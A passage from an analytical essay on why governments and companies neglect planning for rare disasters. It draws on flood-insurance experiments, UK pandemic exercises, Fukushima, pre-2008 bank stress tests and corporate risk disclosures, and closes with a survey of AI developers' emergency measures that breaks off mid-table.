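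The gain was only 5.7 points among people in flood-prone counties, perhaps because 72% of them already bought insurance when they saw the 1% figure. Among people who experienced a flood during the game, the gain disappeared in the next round, apparently because many insured people dropped their coverage, but the gain later returned.

Two of the experiments examined why the longer period works. A 5% chance over five years persuaded almost as many people to buy insurance as a 26% chance over 30 years or an 87% chance over 200 years. That would make sense if many people had a threshold between 1% and 5%. But when the experimenters varied the probability and the period separately, purchases kept rising with the probability, so a single threshold cannot fully explain the results.

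People also made too little allowance for the length of the period. A 63% chance over ten years is about 9.5% a year, while 63% over 200 years is only about 0.5% a year. The annual risk is 19 times higher in the first case, but showing people the 63% figure increased purchases only about twice as much. The 200-year figure increased purchases even among people who knew their game would last fewer than 25 rounds, so part of the effect seems to come from seeing a bigger number rather than from understanding the risk better. Giving people both the one-year and 30-year figures is fairer, and in the flood-prone counties it seemed to preserve some of the gain.

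Converting an annual risk into a long-term one is harder for AI than for floods. The chance of a flood changes slowly, so anyone can convert 1% a year into 26% over 30 years. The risk of an AI catastrophe could be concentrated in a few years or change with each generation of models, so forecasters have to estimate each period separately. Ministers can make better decisions if they see the experts' slow-progress figures for both 2030 and 2100, rather than only the one that suits someone's argument.

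### From households to institutions

Homeowners pay their own flood insurance premiums and receive most of the benefit, so their choices are useful for studying neglect of small risks without the incentive problems of a company that could leave outsiders to bear the damage. Because homeowners don't have those incentive problems, their behaviour can't show how much of an institution's limited planning comes from neglect.

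Insurance is also an imperfect analogy for a contingency plan, because it transfers the cost of a flood to someone else without reducing the damage. A large government can sensibly go without insurance because it can absorb most losses itself, but this does not justify going without a plan that would reduce the damage by more than the plan costs.

An institution can hire people to do the arithmetic, and it doesn't have to decide again every year. Gallagher suggests multi-year or automatically renewed flood policies, so that households stay covered after they forget the last flood. A ministry can similarly give a plan a permanent budget and a named official to maintain it. But an institution can also make neglect permanent. If one official decides that risks below 1% don't belong on the register, that threshold applies to everyone the ministry is supposed to protect, including people who would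 have bought the insurance.

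## Pandemic plans before Covid-19

Before 2020, the British government planned for an influenza pandemic that could kill 820,000 people and for outbreaks of other new diseases that could kill about 200. Because many of the same officials and ministers were responsible for both, comparing the two is a better test of how a low estimate affects planning than comparing different countries or companies. The comparison is still imperfect because Britain had much more experience with influenza.

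### Two risks in the same assessment

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), from Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, compares the worst cases that officials used in three successive national risk assessments. Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the inquiry.

| Year | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another emerging infection |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
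| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19 is a coronavirus disease, so it belonged in the last column. It killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, over a thousand times the 2019 figure.

Influenza topped the government's list of civil emergencies from 2005 until just before Covid-19. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, he was told in his first briefing that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and that a very bad one would kill 750,000 people. Multiplying the two gives 22,500 deaths a year, which is too high because most pandemics are milder than the worst case. Even if an average pandemic killed a tenth as many people, the expected loss would be 2,250 lives a year, or $22.5 billion at the $10 million per life that American agencies use.

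Officials gave other infections a low rating mostly because they estimated that the harm would be low. They scored each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. Papers released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) show that in 2014 influenza scored 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, while emerging infections scored 3 for both. The papers also show that by 2016 officials thought it highly probable that a new infection would arise abroad. They had raised the likelihood score for emerging infections to 4, but the impact score was still 3.

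The officials made the same kind of mistake as the New York homeowners who expected a flood but underestimated the damage. In one assessment form that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published, the health department had low confidence in its likelihood estimate for emerging infections but moderate confidence in its impact estimate, which was too low.

### How one worst case stood for many diseases

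These death tolls came from the reasonable worst case method. For each risk, the responsible department described the most severe version it considered plausible, then estimated how likely that version was and how much harm it would do. In 2014 and 2016, officials dropped any scenario with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. Planners used the remaining scenarios to decide what the country needed. The method is meant to keep them from preparing only for an average emergency or trying to prepare for every imaginable disaster.

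Officials left out a coronavirus pandemic because they used a single scenario to represent all new infections except influenza. They based it on SARS, a coronavirus that spread from China in 2002 and 2003 and caused only one confirmed infection in Britain. The cut-off does not explain the omission, because even a 0.1% chance each year would have meant a chance of about 0.5% over five years, a hundred times the cut-off.

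An expert committee advised in 2013 that another outbreak like SARS was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger one. The health department still planned only for a SARS-sized outbreak, in effect treating the unknown risk of a larger one as zero.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a new infection causes a small outbreak that kills 200 people in 20% of years, and a pandemic that kills 200,000 in 0.5% of years. On average, the small outbreaks kill 40 people a year and the pandemics kill 1,000, so an assessment that includes only the small outbreaks leaves out 96% of the expected deaths.

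Officials assumed that plans for influenza would work for any other pandemic, an idea they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". But the two scenarios rested on opposite assumptions. Influenza planners prepared to live with a disease they could not stop, and their estimate of deaths assumed that nothing would slow it. Planners for the other infection expected contact tracing to bring it under control quickly. Neither group prepared to suppress an infection that was already spreading widely.

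Deirdre Hine, who reviewed Britain's response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, warned in 2010 that people could mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that the secretariat lacked the staff to prepare several pandemic scenarios. Preparing one more scenario, for a coronavirus pandemic, would have taken work, but very little compared with the possible losses.

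Hallett concludes that planners should give less weight to likelihood. That would not have corrected this mistake, because emerging infections already had a fairly high likelihood score. Hallett also recommends assessing several scenarios of different severity for each risk, which addresses the problem much more directly.

### What Britain had ready

Britain's national strategy for pandemic influenza dated from 2011. Officials planned for a pandemic in which half the population might fall ill and up to 2.5% of them die. They aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in the worst three. They expected hospitals to provide only emergency care, and the public to follow advice voluntarily. They thought it almost certainly impossible to keep the virus out or contain it, and they didn't plan for a lockdown. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, later called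 this a flawed doctrine, though he had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months when Covid-19 arrived.

The government also kept stockpiles of protective equipment for a pandemic. Christopher Wormald, then the health department's most senior official, told the inquiry that supplies never ran out nationally in 2020, though some places had shortages. Hancock said it had been hard to get equipment out of the stockpiles quickly.

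For other infections, the preparations were designed for only a few patients. After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, the health service commissioned four centres, with two beds each, to treat dangerous airborne diseases. Public Health England, the agency then responsible for controlling infections, could trace the contacts of small numbers of patients. It considered a few hundred cases a large outbreak and never planned to carry out mass testing.

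National risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for the plan, received nothing and doubts it ever existed. Individual agencies had their own plans. For example, Public Health England (2017) drew up a response plan for cases of MERS, a deadlier coronavirus found mainly in the Middle East.

Eight beds and a contact-tracing team may have been a reasonable response to a disease that would kill 200 people. If so, the low estimate did not crowd out planning. Officials had neglected planning earlier, when they did not estimate the probability of a much larger outbreak and nobody had to decide what to do about one.

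### Exercise Alice

British officials rehearsed for SARS in 2003 and for MERS in 2016, although they thought the risk of MERS to UK residents was very low. Scotland's MERS exercise was called Iris, and England's was called Alice. Public Health England's *The report on Exercise Alice* (2016) describes a one-day discussion in London on 15 February 2016, which the chief medical officer, Sally Davies, had requested. In the scenario, travellers returned from Saudi Arabia with MERS, and three of them went to different hospitals with flu-like symptoms. The outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts.

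The 32 participants could not agree on whether to quarantine people by force or ask them to isolate themselves, and asked for a paper comparing the costs and benefits. They also wanted a way to increase laboratory testing, a live database of contacts, a training video on protective equipment, and a briefing on South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak in 2015. They listed 12 actions in all, but the column for who would carry out each one was blank.

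Wormald told the inquiry that the department had partly carried out some of the actions but had not completed them all. The unfinished ones included the South Korean briefing and the work on quarantine. Officials had paused a project on East Asian quarantine methods because of their workload. The Local Government Association, whose members would have had to help people in isolation, did not learn of the exercise until 2022.

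A government spokeswoman correctly told The London Economic that Alice was not an exercise for a coronavirus pandemic and that MERS spreads less easily than Covid-19. Finishing the 12 actions would not have produced a national testing system, but a decision about quarantine and a study of South Korea would have been useful against either disease.

Officials at Exercise Alice considered the risk very low but still thought the possible harm worth a day of senior people's time, which doesn't fit the simple view that people ignore any risk below some threshold. They stopped when the next step required someone to take responsibility for weeks or months of work.

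### Exercise Cygnus

The British government ranked influenza as its top risk, so if low probability estimates were the main obstacle to planning, Britain should have been well prepared for it. Exercise Cygnus tested the country's preparedness over three days in October 2016, with more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency groups and prisons. The exercise began in the seventh week of an imaginary pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

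The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and drew 22 detailed lessons. Hospitals, social care and mortuaries could not expand enough. Hospitals planned to move patients into social care, which would need a lot of support to take them. Because the exercise started in week seven of the simulated pandemic, nobody practised stopping the disease early.

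In June 2020, three months into the first lockdown, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete across the UK, and eight were incomplete in Scotland. Ministers had set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in March 2017 to carry out the work by early 2018. The board produced a draft emergency law and made some progress on handling large numbers of deaths, but it did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. The ministerial committee above it did not meet after February 2017. Hancock told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

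Ministers had not dismissed the risk of a pandemic. They ranked it first, rehearsed for it and started work on the problems they found. A 3% annual chance may still have seemed small to them if they considered only the next year, though it comes to about 26% over ten years. But their failure to finish the work is easier to explain by what officials gained or lost by finishing it than by a tendency to neglect small risks.

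In 2018 and 2019, the government moved emergency planners to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Unlike a pandemic, Brexit had a date, and it dominated the news. Voters seldom notice preparations for a pandemic. Hallett also blames bureaucracy, staff turnover and secrecy, which can leave work unfinished even when everyone wants it done.

Moving the planners may have been the right decision. If the unfinished work would have saved 1,000 lives in a pandemic, a year's delay would mean 30 more deaths on average, using the government's own 3% estimate. At $10 million per life, that is a loss of $300 million. Preparing for a no-deal exit that threatened medicine supplies within months might have been worth that much. The preparation also left Britain with larger stocks of critical medicines and about 15,000 extra staff, some of whom could help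 when Covid-19 arrived. But the influenza work was already late. Hammond had complained in August 2017 that the health department was not giving it enough resources, and the board had missed its original deadline before most of the Brexit work began.

### Countries with a recent outbreak

After its MERS outbreak, South Korea added hospital and isolation beds and organised public and private laboratories so they could expand testing quickly. Taiwan, which SARS had hit, could also increase testing and quarantine people within days. Britain had one confirmed SARS case and three Ebola cases, and Hallett thinks the mild 2009 influenza pandemic gave the country a false sense of security.

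This resembles how Americans buy flood insurance after a flood, but South Korea and Taiwan used their experience to build laboratories and procedures that lasted longer than an insurance policy. They also learned about their own exposure and found weaknesses in their hospitals, so part of the difference was probably a sensible response to evidence. Britain could have learned from the same evidence if it had finished the briefing on South Korea.

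### The United States

The United States also rehearsed for an influenza pandemic shortly before Covid-19. The City of Chicago (2019) lists four events in the Crimson Contagion series, from a discussion among federal health staff in January 2019 to a large exercise from 13 to 16 August. In the scenario, H7N9 bird flu had begun to spread between people. Tourists carried the virus out of China, and 110 million Americans were forecast to fall ill, according to a HuffPost article drawing on a *New York Times* report. A draft assessment found the country unprepared, and the Trump administration did little to act on many of the lessons.

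The August exercise ended less than five months before the outbreak in Wuhan became known. That left enough time to settle who was in charge and order some supplies, but not to build factories or laboratories. The public had little chance to press for either of the feasible steps, because the health department (HHS) released its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) only in September 2020, after a freedom of information request.

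Masks are a clearer case of neglected preparation because the government had years to act. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, it handed out tens of millions of N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that protect the wearer from airborne particles, from the national stockpile. It had still not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived.

Replacing the masks would have been worthwhile even at a low estimate of the risk. If 100 million masks cost $100 million, including storage, and last five years, they cost $20 million a year. If a pandemic has a 3% chance of happening each year, the masks break even if they prevent about $670 million in harm when one occurs, or 67 deaths at $10 million per life. Officials probably left the masks unreplaced because nobody had to do this calculation and other supplies took priority in the budget. It is hard to believe they thought 100 million masks would save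 fewer than 67 lives.

### The preparedness ranking

In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, and researchers at Johns Hopkins University published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States came first and Britain second. Both later had more Covid-19 deaths per person than many lower-ranked countries, including South Korea, which came ninth.

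Early comparisons across many countries found that higher scores on the index were not associated with fewer reported deaths, and were sometimes associated with more. Defenders of the index replied that reported deaths are a poor measure of how well a country coped, because poorer countries tend to have younger populations and to leave more deaths unrecorded.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose everyone in two countries catches a disease that kills 1% of people over 65 and 0.02% of everyone else. If 20% of the first country's population is over 65, 216 people die per 100,000. If 5% of the second country's population is over 65, 69 die per 100,000. If the first country records every death but the second records only a third, their official figures are 216 and 23. The first country's death rate appears about nine times as high, although the disease was equally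 dangerous to people of the same age in both.

Later researchers adjusted for age and used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normally expected number. They found that countries with higher scores did better on average, though the United States remained a conspicuous exception. The index therefore seems to measure something useful worldwide, but it is a poor guide to differences between rich countries. Laboratories and written plans earn points whether or not a government uses them well. Hallett adds that Britain's high rank might have reassured ministers, even though the country was prepared only to carry out its 2011 strategy. The government largely abandoned that strategy in the first weeks of the pandemic.

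### What Britain has changed

British officials now consider more than one kind of pandemic. The national assessment that followed Covid-19, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, includes a general pandemic scenario with no assumption about how the disease spreads. The UK government's *Health security risk assessment* (2025) still relies on reasonable worst cases, but these now include a coronavirus pandemic that overwhelms the health service, according to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors.

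The government also held a much broader exercise, called Pegasus, in autumn 2025. Its three main days were 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. Thousands of participants responded to a simulated outbreak of a new enterovirus that emerged on a fictional island and spread. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness. Unlike Cygnus, Pegasus covered the early stages of an outbreak, when containment might still work. A minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that a final exercise on recovery would follow that summer, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

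Early findings from Pegasus went into the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaced the 2011 document in March 2026. The government promised the full findings for winter 2026, more than a year after the three main days of the exercise ended. Hallett had recommended publishing a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six, so that lessons would not go unassigned as they had after Alice.

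About £1 billion in health protection investment supports the new strategy, according to HefmA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*. National Health Executive, a trade magazine, lists measures that Britain lacked in 2020, including services for mass testing and contact tracing, larger stocks of laboratory supplies and a draft law covering different kinds of pandemic. These should help against diseases nobody has predicted.

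But the UK government says the strategy is not a plan for responding to a pandemic and does not set out operational roles and responsibilities. The government could meet all the strategy's targets by 2030 and still need a separate contingency plan that names who will order mass testing, who will carry it out and who will support the people told to stay at home.

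## Company plans for rare disasters

Companies ought to be better than public officials at planning for disasters, because a disaster can cost a company's owners all their money, while officials who prepare badly for a pandemic do not lose their own. Even so, investigators of ruined companies often find that managers had heard of the danger and done little. Some managers may have thought the disaster too unlikely to prepare for, and others may have seen that preparing would not be profitable. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 and the banking crisis of 2008 offer evidence for both explanations.

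### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The plant's reactor buildings stood 10 metres above the sea and its seawater pumps only 4 metres. In 2002 a government panel concluded that a large earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench offshore. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used that assessment to calculate that a tsunami at the plant could exceed 15 metres.

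Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive at TEPCO, wanted the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question first, so he did not order a sea wall. TEPCO had still added no protection on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake caused a tsunami that flooded the site to about 14 metres above sea level. The water destroyed emergency generators, wiring and batteries. Three reactors melted down, and the authorities evacuated about 150,000 people.

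The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), set up by Japan's parliament, interviewed 1,167 people and found that TEPCO had used probability in two incompatible ways. TEPCO relied on a biased calculation to argue that a large tsunami was improbable. It also argued that such calculations were too uncertain to guide safety decisions, and used this as a reason to postpone those decisions. Managers who simply treated a small probability as zero would not have needed the second argument, so TEPCO's managers seem to have been looking for reasons to wait.

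The commission's explanation was that new safety rules would have interfered with running the reactors and weakened TEPCO's position in lawsuits. When the tsunami risk came up, managers asked whether it might lead to a shutdown or a court case, and ignored the danger to the public. They also assumed that the government would take final responsibility, an example of charity hazard. The commission also found that power companies had been improperly involved in the Society of Civil Engineers' method for estimating tsunami heights, so the society was not neutral.

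### A blackout nobody had to plan for

A reactor needs cooling for days after it shuts down, and most cooling systems need electricity. Engineers call the loss of both the outside grid and the emergency generators a station blackout. Japan's nuclear regulator told power companies they didn't have to plan for a station blackout because it was unlikely and the plants had other safeguards. It then had the companies write the justification for this themselves.

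The regulator's first reason is a clear example of treating a small probability as zero. The second reason failed because the generators and distribution equipment were all in or near the plant, so one wave could disable nearly everything. Otherwise, reliable generators would have weakened the case for a plan to manage without them. The regulator also asked for the reasoning after it had announced its conclusion, which suggests that it did not rely much on the estimate.

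The consequences of this became clear within hours. TEPCO's emergency manual assumed that workers could read the reactors' instruments, which failed when the power went out. Workers had to release pressure from the reactors by torchlight, using instructions with missing diagrams. TEPCO's chairman and president were both away and had different ideas of how the emergency organisation was supposed to work. The off-site centre meant to link the plant to the government had also lost power. When the government ordered the first evacuation that evening, only 20% of residents in the plant's host town knew there had been an accident.

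American regulators decided differently about a similar risk. A 1975 study of two US nuclear plants found that blackouts, in which a plant loses both the grid and its backup generators, could be an important part of the accident risk at one of them, although the total risk was small. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took up blackouts as a safety issue in 1979 and later required plants to be able to cope with one for a limited time. The industry objected that blackouts were extremely unlikely, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Dark and Dangerous*. In March 1990 the Vogtle plant in Georgia had one. One of its generators had been taken apart for maintenance, and the other started and then stopped.

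Companies in both countries argued that the probability was low, but only Japan's regulator was persuaded. The American rule might not have saved Fukushima, since it typically required plants to cope with a blackout for four or eight hours, and Fukushima's lasted for days. But the commission thought that another set of American measures might have prevented the accident. The NRC had ordered them after the attacks of September 2001 in case of terrorism, but they would have been useful whatever had cut the power.

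An invented plan shows how low the estimate could have been and still justified preparing. Suppose that mobile generators, pumps and regular drills cost 1 billion yen a year and would have saved a tenth of the damage. A court later put the loss to TEPCO at about 13.3 trillion yen, so the plan breaks even at

1 billion / 1.33 trillion ≈ 0.075% a year,

or one such accident in about 1,330 years. Geologists already knew that an enormous tsunami had struck that coast in the year 869, so nobody could safely have assumed that the risk was much lower.

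That plan would have paid for itself for Japan, but perhaps not for TEPCO, because preventing a tenth of the damage would still have left the company ruined. Keeping the water out of the generators would have saved the company, and its shareholders had a lot to lose, since the shares fell by about nine-tenths in 2011. Poor incentives for the company therefore explain the missing contingency plan better than they explain the missing sea wall. To explain the wall, we must also assume either that executives didn't really believe in the tsunami, or that they cared more about the next few years' results than about their shareholders' long-run interests.

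### What the directors could have foreseen

The shareholders sued in March 2012. According to Nuclear Engineering International, 42 of them wanted five former executives to pay TEPCO more than 23 trillion yen. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court found four of the five liable for 13.3 trillion yen. More than half of that was for compensation to victims, according to CNIC's *News Watch*. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports the judges' finding that a nuclear accident "could lead to the collapse of our nation" and that the executives had nevertheless put off decisions about tsunamis.

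The Tokyo High Court reversed the judgment on 6 June 2025, finding that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025). It also found that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures (MarketBeat, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, 2025). The plaintiffs said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, but there had been no later ruling in the suit as of early December 2026.

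In March 2025, the Supreme Court had already upheld the acquittals of two former executives in a separate criminal case. In the Japanese legal commentary *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, Maeda (2025) considered that outcome predictable from earlier decisions on negligence.

The two civil courts disagreed about how to judge a warning, as well as about seismology. The district court started from the size of the possible harm and expected directors to act on a credible warning, much as Huw Price's slogan "big bang, low bar" would require. The High Court asked whether the warning was strong enough to demand action. Such a test works like a threshold of concern if it requires equally strong warnings for disasters of any size. Courts don't have to reason this way. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that people are negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability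 of the harm multiplied by its size, which is the break-even formula.

A strict foreseeability test also gives managers a reason not to investigate risks. A calculation by TEPCO's engineers in 2008 became central to the case against their superiors, and an executive elsewhere could conclude that it is safest never to commission such an estimate. Hamabe raises a problem with the opposite rule in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, asking how much directors should owe for accidents that are extremely unlikely and extremely damaging. No executive could pay 13.3 trillion yen, so a court that awards that much deters executives no more than one that awards everything they own.

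Other Fukushima cases depended on whether precautions would have worked. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay evacuees about 90 million yen but cleared the government, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). The ruling followed a 2022 Supreme Court decision that the accident might well have happened even if the government had ordered protection. The real wave was larger than the one in the 2008 calculation and came from a different direction, so a wall designed for the calculated wave could have failed. This weakens the case for that wall but strengthens the case for preparing to run the plant without power and for putting emergency power supplies on higher ground, which shareholders argued for, according to AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025).

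### Banks and the calm decade

Before 2008, many large banks relied on value at risk, an estimate of how much a bank could lose on a fairly bad day, which analysts usually derived from recent price movements. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said that the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. (The standard deviation measures how far a figure typically differs from its average.) Haldane (2009) calculated in *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* that if price changes followed the usual bell curve, one such day would be expected once in 6 × 10¹²⁴ lifetimes of the universe.

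Andrew Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, concluded that the model was wrong. Its builders had used data from what Haldane called the Golden Decade, a period that British figures show was unusually calm.

| Annual UK figure | Standard deviation, 1998–2007 | Standard deviation since 1857 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.6 points | 2.7 points |
| Retail price inflation | 0.9 points | 5.9 points |
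| Unemployment rate | 0.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Earnings growth | 0.5 points | 6.4 points |

In a one-in-25-year slump over the whole record, GDP fell by about 3.8%. A bell curve fitted to the calm decade, when growth averaged 2.9%, puts such a slump 11 standard deviations below average, with a probability of less than one in a billion billion billion. A curve fitted to the whole record, over which growth averaged 2%, puts it about two standard deviations below average, with a probability of about one in 60.

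A banker who believed the first figure had no reason to plan for a slump. This is not strictly crowding out, because the banker responded sensibly to a mistaken estimate. But believing that estimate required complete confidence in the model. A banker who allowed a 1% chance that the long record was the better guide would have put the risk at about one in 6,000, nearly all of it from the possibility that the model was wrong.

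Haldane offered three explanations for the banks' failure, and they support different views. The first, disaster myopia, supports the neglect view. It is the tendency to underestimate rare events that last happened long ago, and to treat their probability as zero once it falls below some level. To show how much this could matter, Haldane priced insurance against falls in the British stock market using only data from the calm years. A seller using this method in mid-2007 would have charged about 45% too little for cover against any fall in share prices, and nearly 90% too little for cover that paid out only after prices had halved.

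The second explanation concerns the links between banks. A bank's losses depend on whether the banks that owe it money can pay, which depends on who owes money to them. Haldane found that the median risk estimate for a group of British banks rose by around 40% under the assumption that other banks were in trouble too. Yet a 2005 survey by a committee of central banks had found that only a small minority of firms considered several shocks at once. A bank would have needed a map of the whole financial system to understand fully what the collapse of Lehman Brothers would do, and even the authorities had no such map.

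This fits Kunreuther and Pauly's search-cost model better than it fits simple neglect. Each bank could reasonably decide that the map was too expensive to draw, even though the banks would have gained collectively from having one. It also partly supports the incentive view, since a bank that fails does not pay for the damage it spreads.

Haldane's third explanation is incentives. Some years before the crisis, British officials asked a group of banks what disasters they tested themselves against, and the scenarios were surprisingly mild. One banker explained that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test and show it to management. In a shock that bad, the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs anyway, and the government would have to rescue the bank.

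One frank remark is weak evidence, and some executives did have a great deal to lose. Richard Fuld, who ran Lehman Brothers, held shares in it that had been worth hundreds of millions of dollars and became nearly worthless. A selfish executive who saw the collapse coming would have sold, so Fuld's losses suggest that people at his level did not foresee it, whatever their staff understood.

Events after the crash are better evidence for the incentive view. Officials asked banks to calculate how they would fare in a slump like the one already under way. By then nobody could have thought a slump improbable, but some banks still lacked the capacity to plan for one quickly. They replied that the work would take months, because they ran such tests only once a year for their regulators. Haldane concluded that banks had been using stress tests to manage regulation rather than risk. Governments have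 since made the largest banks write plans for their own failure.

### The companies nobody investigates

Commissions of inquiry investigate companies after something has gone wrong. They don't study a plant that ignored tsunamis and was never hit by one, or a bank that prepared for a crash and survived it without trouble. Without these cases for comparison, it is hard to learn from inquiries why companies don't plan.

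Suppose 1,000 plants each face a 1% chance of a severe flood over a decade, and every board knows it. Half of the boards write a good plan and half write none. Floods strike five plants in each group. The plans contain the damage at four of the five prepared plants, which leaves six disasters for investigators to study. They find that all six boards had thought a flood unlikely and that five had no plan. These findings are good evidence that plans help, but they give no evidence about why some boards didn't write one. In particular, they don't show that the low estimate caused the neglect, because another 499 boards held the same estimate and did write plans.

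People who review a disaster afterward know which warning came true. TEPCO's 2008 calculation looks decisive now, but a large power company receives many alarming estimates, and most concern things that never happen. Investigators of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill faced the same difficulty. To judge whether managers were unreasonable, a reviewer would need to know how many equally credible warnings they received and what acting on all of them would have cost.

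The commission visited two neighbouring plants that can be compared with Fukushima. Tohoku Electric Power Company's Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake, and the wave there was about 13 metres high, but the plant stood about 14.8 metres above the sea and shut down safely. At the Tokai Daini plant, further south, the Japan Atomic Power Company had recently raised a wall around the seawater pumps. The plant lost one of its three emergency generators and kept its reactor cool with the other two.

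All three companies had the same regulator and liability law, and could expect much the same help from the government. The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and doubted that other Japanese people in the same positions would have done better. Onagawa and Tokai Daini suggest that some did. They also suggest that a company's actions depend on its engineers' and managers' beliefs about tsunamis as well as its incentives. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TEPCO, because a company can choose high ground cheaply before it builds a plant but cannot choose it afterwards. High ground, like the wall at Tokai Daini, also serves to prevent flooding, so the comparison reveals little about which company had a better plan for losing power.

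### Pandemics in annual reports

Counting what all companies did before a disaster avoids the selection problem. Publicly traded American companies must file annual reports, and all but the smaller ones must include a section on risks that could hurt investors. Of 2,427 such reports from 2018, excluding those of health care companies and drug wholesalers, only 509 (about 21%) used any of 18 terms such as "pandemic", "epidemic", "SARS" or "infectious disease". None mentioned a coronavirus. Southwest Airlines listed tornadoes, wars and computer viruses in its nine pages on risks, but no disease.

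The companies that mentioned disease were not the ones most exposed to it. If managers had understood their exposure, the industries that warned most should have had the worst share returns when Covid-19 arrived. Between early February and late March 2020, the correlation between warnings and returns was 0.137, which is slightly positive rather than clearly negative. Food companies often mentioned pandemics, and their shares held up relatively well. Fewer than 6% of oil companies mentioned them, and oil shares fell by nearly 60%, although a price war between Saudi Arabia and Russia caused part of that fall.

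Four companies in five did not mention pandemics in their annual reports. Adding a sentence costs almost nothing, so the expense of planning can't explain the omission, which looks like neglect. The four companies that used pandemic-related terms most did most of their business in Asia, where people remembered SARS. South Korea and Taiwan similarly prepared better for Covid-19 after outbreaks of their own.

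A company may have little to gain from disclosing a rare risk. KLU's *COVID-19 Paper*, a summary of research at a university in Hamburg, describes how the share prices of companies that had disclosed the risk of an epidemic in reports filed in 2019 fell when one arrived. Their shares clearly gained only when there was good news about the disease. These companies may simply have been more exposed, but a manager who watched the share price would not have learned to be more candid.

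Counting words also misses weaknesses that managers knew about without naming the cause. *Firm-Level Risk Exposures and Stock Returns in the Wake of COVID-19* (2020) used the same kind of pre-pandemic risk sections to explain why some shares fell much further than others. It found that bad news about the virus hurt companies whose reports had described a heavy dependence on travel, traditional shops or aircraft production. An airline that tells investors it would suffer if people stopped flying can plan how to get through months without passengers, whether the cause is a virus or a war.

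A company's risk section may not show whether it had contingency plans, because the section has to describe dangers but not who will deal with them. CNO Financial Group, an insurer, used the word "pandemic" more than any other company, but in its two paragraphs on the subject it said little more than that one could happen.

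## How AI developers and governments prepare

The leading AI developers have thought a great deal about catastrophe, whereas most companies that left pandemics out of their annual reports had probably given pandemics little thought. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at up to 20%. If low estimates are the reason contingency plans are thin, these companies should have good plans, and companies whose leaders dismiss the danger should have poor ones.

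### Nine developers and one survey question

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded the safety practices of nine developers, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The Institute also surveyed each company and asked which of five emergency measures it had in place.

Two of the five measures are technical. A company should be able to replace a faulty model with an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and to quickly restrict what a model can do, for example by cutting off its access to the web. A company could claim either measure only if it had tested it in the past year, including on models that only its own staff use. The other three are a full live drill in the past year, a written plan with a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster, and round-the-clock contacts in the relevant government agencies. A company with all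 five would have most of what a contingency plan requires.

| Developer | Rollback | Restricting capabilities | Live drill | Written plan | Government contacts | Existential safety grade | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Links only | Links only | Links only | Links only | Links only | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Described | Described | Not mentioned | Partly described | Not mentioned | D+ | C |
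| Google DeepMind | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer | D | C |
| Meta | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No survey | No survey | No survey | No survey | No survey | F | D- |
| xAI | No survey | No survey | No survey | No survey | No survey | F | F |
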